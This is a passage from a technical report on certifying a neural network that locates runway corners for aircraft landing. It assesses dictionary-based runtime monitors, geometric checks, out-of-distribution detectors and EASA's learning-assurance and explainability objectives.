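Valentin and colleagues also fitted the dictionary to the same test images, including the 30% held out for evaluating the monitor. The dictionary does not use labels, so the effect of this overlap may be small, but they fitted it to embeddings from the runway crops and none from the runway-free ones. They also do not report whether they kept each airport on one side of the split.

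### Cases the test leaves out

The test shows that 34 atoms are enough to tell whether a crop contains the runway. An earlier stage is already supposed to ensure this, and the harder cases are those in which the crop looks roughly right:

| Case | Why the monitor might accept a bad estimate |
|---|---|
| One corner hidden | The other three corners can keep the same atoms active |
| A taxiway that looks like a runway | It also has tarmac, straight edges and painted lines |
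| The wrong parallel runway | Every runway atom may be active |
| New weather | Haze may hide the far end but leave the near markings visible |

Averaging makes the first case difficult. Suppose an edge atom has an amount of 4 at each corner. If one corner disappears, the atom's amount in the summary falls from 4 to 3, but the monitor still records a 1. The limit of eight atoms may also cause the monitor to omit an atom that matters at only one corner, because the summary combines at least four patches in a typical image and each patch can have eight atoms of its own.

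The test also treats every crop with a runway as acceptable, even when the model makes large errors on it. Guérin and colleagues found that this is a poor way to train a monitor. When they fitted one monitor without the images the classifier got wrong, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with little change in precision. For the runway model, the developers could count a crop as acceptable only if its corner error is below two pixels. They already have the error for every test image, so they could also check whether the trust score falls as the error rises.

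### Distance-based and ensemble detectors

Valentin and colleagues say their monitor complements distance-based and ensemble detectors because it also identifies which expected atoms are missing. They do not compare its performance with either.

A common distance-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding is from the training embeddings, allowing for how much they vary in each direction. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods are unreliable because a new kind of input can produce familiar features. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not learned what separates dogs from cats, and the detector's area under the ROC curve was only 0.537. A network that has never needed to tell runways from taxiways may likewise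 give them similar embeddings.

Li and colleagues also found that using only the most informative directions raised the area by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other kinds. This is a concern for the runway monitor because the classifier selected its 34 atoms using only crops without a runway, and a different set might work better for taxiways or haze. The networks in these experiments were classifiers, so the numbers may not hold for a model that returns coordinates.

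According to Li and colleagues, ensembles do not solve the problem either. Several runway models trained on the same images could all identify the same taxiway as the runway.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some errors, because models also fail on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. For images of new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

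### Three monitors on runway images

The most relevant comparison comes from Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against the specified approach. The second checked brightness, saturation and two other image statistics. The third checked whether values in the layer before the output stayed within the ranges seen in correct detections. The results are percentages of all 2,212 test images:

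| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The internal monitor caught almost as many errors as each of the others, with less than half as many false alarms. The three monitors mostly caught different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. But together they still missed about half the errors and rejected about 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly (31.1% of all images). Some of those rejections were justified, because the aircraft was outside the specified approach. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

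The internal monitor did much worse on corrupted images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The image-statistics monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues explain that noise disturbs the network's internals and so any monitor that depends on them. A monitor that uses atoms, unlike theirs, would depend on the same kind of internals. They recommend checking the image first and using the internal monitor on images that pass.

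Input monitors can also give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. For automated parking, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes feeding measured conditions such as light, fog and speed into a probabilistic model that estimates how likely the obstacle detector is to work correctly.

### Checking the corners against the geometry

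The 2025 landing system of Valentin and colleagues has an output check adapted from satellite navigation. The network estimates the location of each runway corner and the uncertainty of that location. The system computes the pose that best fits these estimates, uses it to project the known runway corners back into the image, and compares the projected corners with the estimated ones. If the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties, the system rejects all the corner estimates. In a test, the team simulated errors that misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 m, and the check clearly separated these cases from normal ones.

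Unlike the atom monitor, this check has a threshold based on a false-alarm rate. Four corners give eight measurements, and the pose uses up six, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the total squared difference *r*², measured in units of the predicted uncertainty, exceeds a threshold τ² with probability

$$P(r^2 > \tau^2) = e^{-\tau^2/2}$$

A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 therefore gives a τ of about 4.8. However, the uncertainties have to be accurate. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* partly attributes the good calibration of its estimates to the limited variety of its landing images, so calibration might be worse on unfamiliar runways. The newer vision transformer gives no uncertainties, so developers would have to add them before using this check.

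*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to faults that pass the check. It calculates a protection level, a limit that the pose error should exceed only with a specified small probability, even if a fault is undetected. If the protection level is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the pilot or autopilot must use other instruments.

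In Bruvik and colleagues' simulation, the camera was 1 km from a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, and each image coordinate had a typical error of one pixel. The protection level along the direction of flight fell from over 400 m with four corners to below 26 m with 30 points along the runway edges. Using four corners also allows for only one faulty corner at a time, because two good corners give four measurements, too few to determine a pose. The calculation assumes that each corner is faulty in one image out of 10,000, but they have not yet measured the real rate.

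The geometric check cannot detect errors that are consistent with another pose. If an image's colours shift all four corners one pixel to the left, a slightly different pose fits almost perfectly. The atom monitor would probably accept this image too, since all the runway atoms are active. Both checks could also accept the wrong parallel runway. But the geometric check might reject many of the crops without a runway, because four points placed on background are unlikely to fit the known runway. The developers should run it on those crops to find out how much the atom monitor adds.

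### Failures shared with the dictionary

The atom monitor's main advantage is that it shows the reason for a rejection. If the threshold-marking atom was missing on three approaches to the same airport, engineers could trace the problem to worn paint. With an alarm based on distance alone, they would know only that the images were unusual.

This explanation depends on the dictionary being right. If an atom labelled "runway edge" responds to any dark strip, the error inflates the measured reliance on task features and also makes the monitor accept a taxiway as a runway. An assurance case should therefore not count the reliance result and the monitor as independent evidence.

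Features missing from the dictionary cause a similar problem. Matching pursuit uses the closest available atoms even if they fit badly, and the monitor records any match, weak or strong, as 1. It could therefore report threshold markings on a surface the dictionary cannot describe. A simple improvement would be to measure how much of the summary the eight atoms leave unexplained and reject the image if that amount is unusually large.

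Retraining can also make the monitor outdated. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a concept along one direction and kept training, the model encoded the concept along a new direction. An old atom could therefore stay inactive while the retrained runway model still represents the feature, so the developers would have to refit and retest both the monitor and the dictionary.

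## Would such evidence satisfy a certifying authority?

Under the European guidance, evidence about a model's internal features could support an application for certification but would not be enough on its own. Valentin and colleagues present their analysis mainly as an answer to EASA objectives about a system's "situation representation". EASA uses that term for something other than a network's embeddings, so those objectives are a weak basis for the evidence. The guidance's objectives on explainability and runtime monitoring fit the evidence much better.

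### The guidance and its legal status

EASA's framework for trained models centres on learning assurance, a set of planned activities that should show that a model performs its intended function within its operational design domain. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which EASA developed with the Swiss company Daedalean. Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to a design, then back up through tests that check each requirement. For a trained model, the V becomes a W. Engineers prepare data, train the model and evaluate it on test data. Then they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and evaluate it again.

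EASA has published the details in a series of concept papers and is now turning them into rules. The main documents are:

| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Concept Paper, Issue 1 | Guidance for systems that assist people |
| March 2024 | Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Adds systems that work in a team with people |
| 10 November 2025 | Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Proposed rules |
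| 3 June 2026 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft, open for comment until 12 August 2026 |

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA offers its objectives as an early view of what it may expect from applicants, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA can still require applicants to meet such objectives on a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), its special condition for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective of Issue 1. EASA wrote it because the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. Issue 1 covers only systems that assist people, so the special condition does not extend to the teaming objectives in Issue 2.

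EASA made its 2025 proposal in response to the EU's AI Act and intends it as the basis for a framework that could later cover all of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA lists explainability and technical robustness among the main elements of the 2025 proposal. EASA adds that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be. If that limit excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic, evidence about internal features could not make a vision-only landing system eligible.

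EASA (2026) says the draft of Issue 3 extends the guidance to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that September, EASA (2026) described transparency as information about a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It also suggested questions that authorities could ask applicants. The questions cover how the applicant chose the data and verified the model's performance and robustness, but not which internal features the model uses.

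Other bodies are working on the same problem. In Issue 2, EASA planned to complete its guidance partly from ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that EUROCAE and SAE International were then writing. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue learning in service. For cars, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) lists ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, among the emerging standards for AI assurance.

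### What EASA means by "situation representation"

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2A system cooperates by carrying out tasks that the designers allocated to it in advance. A Level 2B system collaborates by sharing situational information with the user, and it can renegotiate who does what. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which people have little or no part in real time.

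The runway study relies on objectives HF-01 and HF-03, from the chapter on human factors. Under HF-01, a system should be able to build its own situation representation, and under HF-03 it should be able to support a shared situation awareness with the user. In a note above them, EASA states that it wrote this group of objectives for Level 2B systems and gives the example of a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a single human pilot.

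A runway model that shows the pilot an estimated position would probably be Level 1. If it sent that estimate to an autopilot under the pilot's supervision, it might be Level 2A, since EASA's examples for that level include an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach. Neither use involves discussion between the model and the pilot. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035.

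EASA defines situation representation as "the machine equivalent of situation awareness", and chose the term to avoid personifying AI. The definition has several parts, and the runway model's embeddings match few of them:

| Part of the definition | In the runway model |
|---|---|
| State of the environment | One cropped image of the runway |
| State of the system | None |
| State of the user | None, apart from the pilot's choice of runway in the coloured square |
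| Processing that helps to project the situation into the near future | None, since the model handles each image separately |

The suggested ways to comply confirm this reading. For HF-01, the applicant should give the system access to the right data for long enough, and enough computing power to process them in time. For HF-03, the system's picture of the situation should reflect the user's, and the system should be able to change it at the user's request. An analysis of atoms would not demonstrate any of this, and a pilot could not request changes to the runway model's embeddings.

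EASA's objectives for monitoring during operation cover the model's input, its output and the level of confidence in the output. Valentin and colleagues list the third as the model's situation representation instead, citing HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05. But HF-05 calls for a system that notices when the user's strategy is poor and argues for a better one. Such a system would have to monitor the situation, which is different from monitoring its own internal features.

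There is still an indirect connection, because a virtual co-pilot would need to know where the aircraft is relative to the runway and could get this from the runway model. Evidence that the model relies on runway features would then make one part of the co-pilot's information, the aircraft's pose, more credible. But the system calculates the pose from the corners, which the model calculates from the embeddings, so a reviewer working from HF-01 would have more reason to ask about errors in the pose than about atoms.

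### The explainability objectives

The better match is in a different chapter, on what EASA calls development and post-operations explainability. This kind of explainability is meant for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. EASA expects these objectives to apply at every level of AI, so they apply to the runway model whether or not it counts as a teammate. The amount of work they require depends mainly on how critical the system is.

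Objective EXP-01 asks the applicant to list the people who need explanations, and EXP-02 to describe what they need. EASA names three goals that the explanations should at least support. The runway analysis could contribute to all of them:

| Goal in EXP-02 | Possible contribution | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the link between input and output | Show which atoms respond to a cue and how far the corners move without them | Effects on the corners that the atoms do not capture |
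| Detect residual bias in the model | Show whether the colours of one image source move the corners | Bias common to all four sources |
| Support the absence of unintended behaviours | Suggest unusual conditions to test | Rare behaviours for which the dictionary has no atom |

The second goal applies to the earlier example of a model that copies one source's faulty labels. If the developers swapped stylistic features between matched images and saw the predicted corners move, they would have found a residual bias of the kind EASA describes.

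In EXP-03, EASA asks the applicant to identify and document the methods that will meet these needs. EASA distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of a single output. Its examples for whole convolutional networks include images that most strongly activate a unit. The pictures of runway atoms are similar, so a reviewer would find the format familiar. EASA's examples for single outputs include saliency maps, some of which change little when the network's weights are randomized. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research, so an applicant could propose better methods.

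EXP-03 sets no minimum standard for how faithful a method must be. An applicant could document a reliance score of 82% and arguably meet the objective's wording, even if a random output step would score 79%. In a later objective, EXP-17, EASA asks applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but that objective concerns explanations for users such as pilots, and EASA suggests no way to comply with it. Until EASA sets a standard, reviewers would have to ask for baselines and control experiments themselves.

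Explanations also cannot replace tests. EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance. Under objective IMP-10, for example, the applicant should verify the model in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for computer vision. The runway study has only clear-weather images. Unless the developers restrict the system to clear weather, this gap would remain even if every atom had a perfect label.

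Internal evidence could still help developers choose which tests to run. EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance for all pairs of the parameters that define the operational design domain. Twenty yes-or-no conditions form 190 pairs with four settings each, or 760 cases. Covering every group of three would take 9,120 cases. A model might work on wet runways, on concrete runways and in low sun, alone or in pairs, but fail when all three occur together. If an atom responded to glare on wet concrete, the developers would know to test that group of three first.

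A reviewer would also need to trust the analysis software. Under the general principle for AI-based tools in EASA's September 2026 paper, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if a safety-related activity relies on the output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The dictionary-learning program may count as such a tool, and an error in it could hide a stylistic feature. The simplest safeguard would be for a second team to write its own program and repeat the analysis.

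### The monitoring objectives

EASA has separate objectives for checks during operation:

| Objective | What the system should be able to do | Candidate for the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in the output | Uncertainty estimates like those of the 2025 landing system |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the operational design domain | Checks on position, weather and image statistics |
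| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within their performance limits | The geometric check on the corners |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is high enough | A limit on the uncertainty |

The atom monitor has no row of its own, but it could contribute to two of the existing rows. EXP-05 covers the inputs' distribution as well as their range, and an image that lacks the usual atoms may be unusual even if the weather and position are within limits. The monitor also produces a probability, which looks like the confidence level that EXP-04 requires.

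That probability needs more work before it can serve this purpose. It estimates whether the crop contains a runway, not whether the corners are accurate. It also depends on how common runway-free crops were in the data used to fit the monitor. Suppose half of the crops had no runway, and the monitor gives a new image a probability of 12%. The odds that the image contains a runway are then 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136 to 1. If only one image in 10,000 lacks a runway in service, the corrected odds are

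$$0.136 \times 9{,}999 \approx 1{,}360 \text{ to } 1$$

The corrected probability is 99.93%, so an image that the monitor rates as highly suspicious would still very probably contain a runway. Even if the developers refitted the monitor to corner errors, as suggested earlier, they would have to check its probabilities on a realistic mix of images.

The monitor is more immediately useful for keeping records. Under EXP-08 and EXP-09, the system should record the results of monitoring and enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards. EASA wants operators to be able to follow long-term trends in deviations, and investigators to be able to reconstruct what happened before an accident. Recording whether each of the monitor's 34 atoms is active would take 34 bits per image, or about 150 kilobytes an hour at ten images a second. These records would supplement the sequence of inputs and outputs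 that EASA also asks for.

The monitor would create new obligations too. Its dictionary and classifier are learned from data, so the applicant should expect EASA's objectives for data and training to apply to them. The applicant would also need procedures for pilots. Under EXP-18, pilots should receive training on how to respond when a monitor raises an alarm, and under EXP-19, they should receive warnings early enough to act on. A monitor that discards the position estimate shortly before touchdown may warn the pilot too late.

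### Combining internal evidence with tests

In the runway study, the test results and the internal analysis share most of their data, though an applicant would naturally present them as two separate reasons to trust the model. Valentin and colleagues used the same test images to measure the corner error, fit the dictionary, label the atoms and calculate the reliance score.

This does not invalidate the corner error. The dictionary does not change the model, so the median of 1.9 pixels still comes from images that the model did not see in training. A problem would arise if the developers used the analysis to improve the model, for example by retraining it to depend less on one atom, and then measured the error on the same images again. They would then have used the test images to design the model. Cima and colleagues give a related warning that evaluating several models on one test set can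 invalidate guarantees about new data unless the developers control this reuse carefully.

A blind spot in the images is harder to deal with. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 10 of 100 candidate models depend on shortcuts and that every sound model passes every check. Testing rejects five of the bad models, which leaves 95 models, five of them bad. The value of the internal analysis now depends on how many of those five it can catch:

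| Bad models the analysis catches | Models left | Bad models left | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 91 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 2.5 of 5 on average | 92.5 | 2.5 | 2.7% |
| 1 of 5 | 94 | 4 | 4.3% |
| None | 95 | 5 | 5.3% |

The second row applies if the analysis catches half of all bad models and its errors are unrelated to those of the tests. The last row applies if all five models depend on clear skies, a dependence that neither the tests nor the analysis can detect with these images. But the analysis can still be useful when it shares data with the tests. If the five models instead rely on X-Plane's colours, held-out X-Plane images will not expose them, but comparing atoms across sources might catch most of them.

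So the number that matters is how often the analysis catches a bad model that has already passed the tests. In symbols, with *T* for passing the tests and *A* for passing the analysis:

$$P(T \text{ and } A \mid \text{bad}) = P(T \mid \text{bad}) \times P(A \mid T, \text{bad})$$

Developers could estimate the last factor by running the control experiment described earlier only on deliberately faulty models that pass the ordinary tests. Using the analysis's overall pass rate for bad models instead would be a mistake. If the analysis caught all of 20 such faulty models that pass the ordinary tests, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 15%, with 95% confidence. That figure would cover only the kinds of fault that the developers thought to introduce.

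Using separate data for each step would remove some of the dependence. About 130 airports in the dataset are reserved for testing. The developers could use 50 to fit the dictionary and label the atoms, 30 to choose thresholds and 50 for a final check. But a final check on fewer airports would give a weaker bound. If the model showed no serious fault at any of 130 independent airports, the upper bound on the share of airports with serious faults would be about 2.3%. With 50 airports, it would be about 6%. Splitting the airports would also not remove the clear-sky blind spot, which would require new images.

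### How much weight should it carry?

Classical assurance requires a thorough understanding of how critical components behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned part and guard it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. They accept that guards often need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings, so they see a spectrum between their approach and attempts to assure the learned part directly.

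A simple guard can be very effective for the runway model. Suppose glare makes the model place the runway edges one pixel too far apart, and the aircraft approaches a 45 m wide runway at 70 m/s. With the camera described earlier, the width of the runway gives these distances:

| True distance | Correct width (pixels) | Estimated width (pixels) | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 13.3 | 14.3 | 2,790 m |
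| 1,000 m | 39.9 | 40.9 | 976 m |

The aircraft takes about 29 seconds to fly the 2,000 m between these points, but the estimates change by only 1,815 m, which implies a speed of about 64 m/s. An inertial navigation system, which measures motion without a camera, would show 70 m/s. A conventional program could detect the disagreement and reject the estimates, even if nobody knew which feature caused the error.

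The same guard would not detect that a model had located the wrong parallel runway, because the estimates would still change at the correct speed. It would also have little time to detect an error that began just before touchdown. The benefit of a guard also depends on whether its misses are independent of the model's errors. If they were independent, and the guard missed only one wrong position in 1,000, the model's allowed failure rate would rise from one in a billion hours to one in a million. Demonstrating that rate would still take three million failure-free hours, or about four months of nonstop flying by 1,000 aircraft.

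Pilots' representatives want a better understanding of the learned part itself. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable on board if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The runway analysis would not fully meet this demand because it leaves the earlier layers unexplained. Valentin and colleagues accept that a deep network cannot currently be explained in full.

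Burton treats evaluations of a model's weaknesses as one of several kinds of evidence, none of which is normally sufficient. EASA's framework similarly combines learning assurance and explainability with a separate part on risk mitigation, and in the special condition EASA refers to the residual risk of the "AI black box". The framework therefore allows for guards but still relies on evidence about the model.

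For a landing system, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is the safer starting point, because engineers can test a speed comparison far more thoroughly than a dictionary of atoms. Internal evidence is most useful for errors that the guards detect poorly, such as those that stay consistent from one image to the next. An applicant should not use internal evidence to justify fewer tests or a weaker guard unless experiments with deliberately faulty models have shown which faults it can detect.

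### What retraining would require

The runway model was pretrained and then retrained for a new task, which EASA calls transfer learning. The applicant would have to analyse whether the original model suits the new task, identify any functions the system does not use, and prepare to deactivate them. Identifying and deactivating an unused menu option in a software package is straightforward, but doing the same for a function of a network is much harder because its general visual skills all share the same weights. For EXP-03, the applicant could reuse explanations of the original model but would have to add to them for the retrained one.

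For models that already have approval, EASA distinguishes four kinds of change and lists which objectives apply again. In the table, the examples for a new application and a new onboard computer are adapted to the runway model:

| Change | Data | Training and test results | Explanation methods (EXP-03) | Confidence, monitoring and recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at another airport | Applies again | Mostly applies again | Applies again | Applies again |
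| New application, such as finding helipads | Applies again | Applies again | Applies again | Applies again |
| New version of the training software | Mostly reusable | Applies again | Applies again | Applies again |
| New onboard computer | Mostly reusable | Mostly reusable | Reusable | Applies again |

Retraining on better images for the same task is not on the list. It would most resemble a combination of the first and third rows, so the applicant should expect to repeat the work on data, training, testing and explanations. A new dictionary takes only minutes to fit, so most of the effort would go into checking the labels and repeating the ablations and control experiments.

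The last row could leave a gap. EASA expects the earlier explanations to remain valid on a new onboard computer, but that computer might use less precise arithmetic, which could change how strongly some atoms are active. Another objective, IMP-06, could close the gap because it requires the applicant to verify that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not damaged the model's defined properties. If one of those properties were a limit on how far a change of style may move a corner, the applicant would have to show that the limit still holds on the new computer.

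The applicant would also need to set acceptance limits before retraining. Across five seeds, the contentful share averaged 81.7% and varied by 5.4 points. If that variation is a standard deviation and the shares follow a bell curve, a minimum of 80% would reject about 38% of retrained models, even if nothing had gone wrong. A developer could retrain with new seeds until one passed, which would select for a lucky score. Reporting every attempt would let the reviewer see this.

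EASA told Halldale that its 2025 proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments, and that updates must be made through controlled, documented changes. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes in advance. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one.

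A similar plan for the runway model might allow retraining to add airports within the same range of weather and runway surfaces. It would specify which images to collect, how to refit the dictionary and the monitor, which faulty models the analysis must catch, and how far a change of style may move a predicted runway corner. A change outside the plan, such as adding night approaches, would need a new application.
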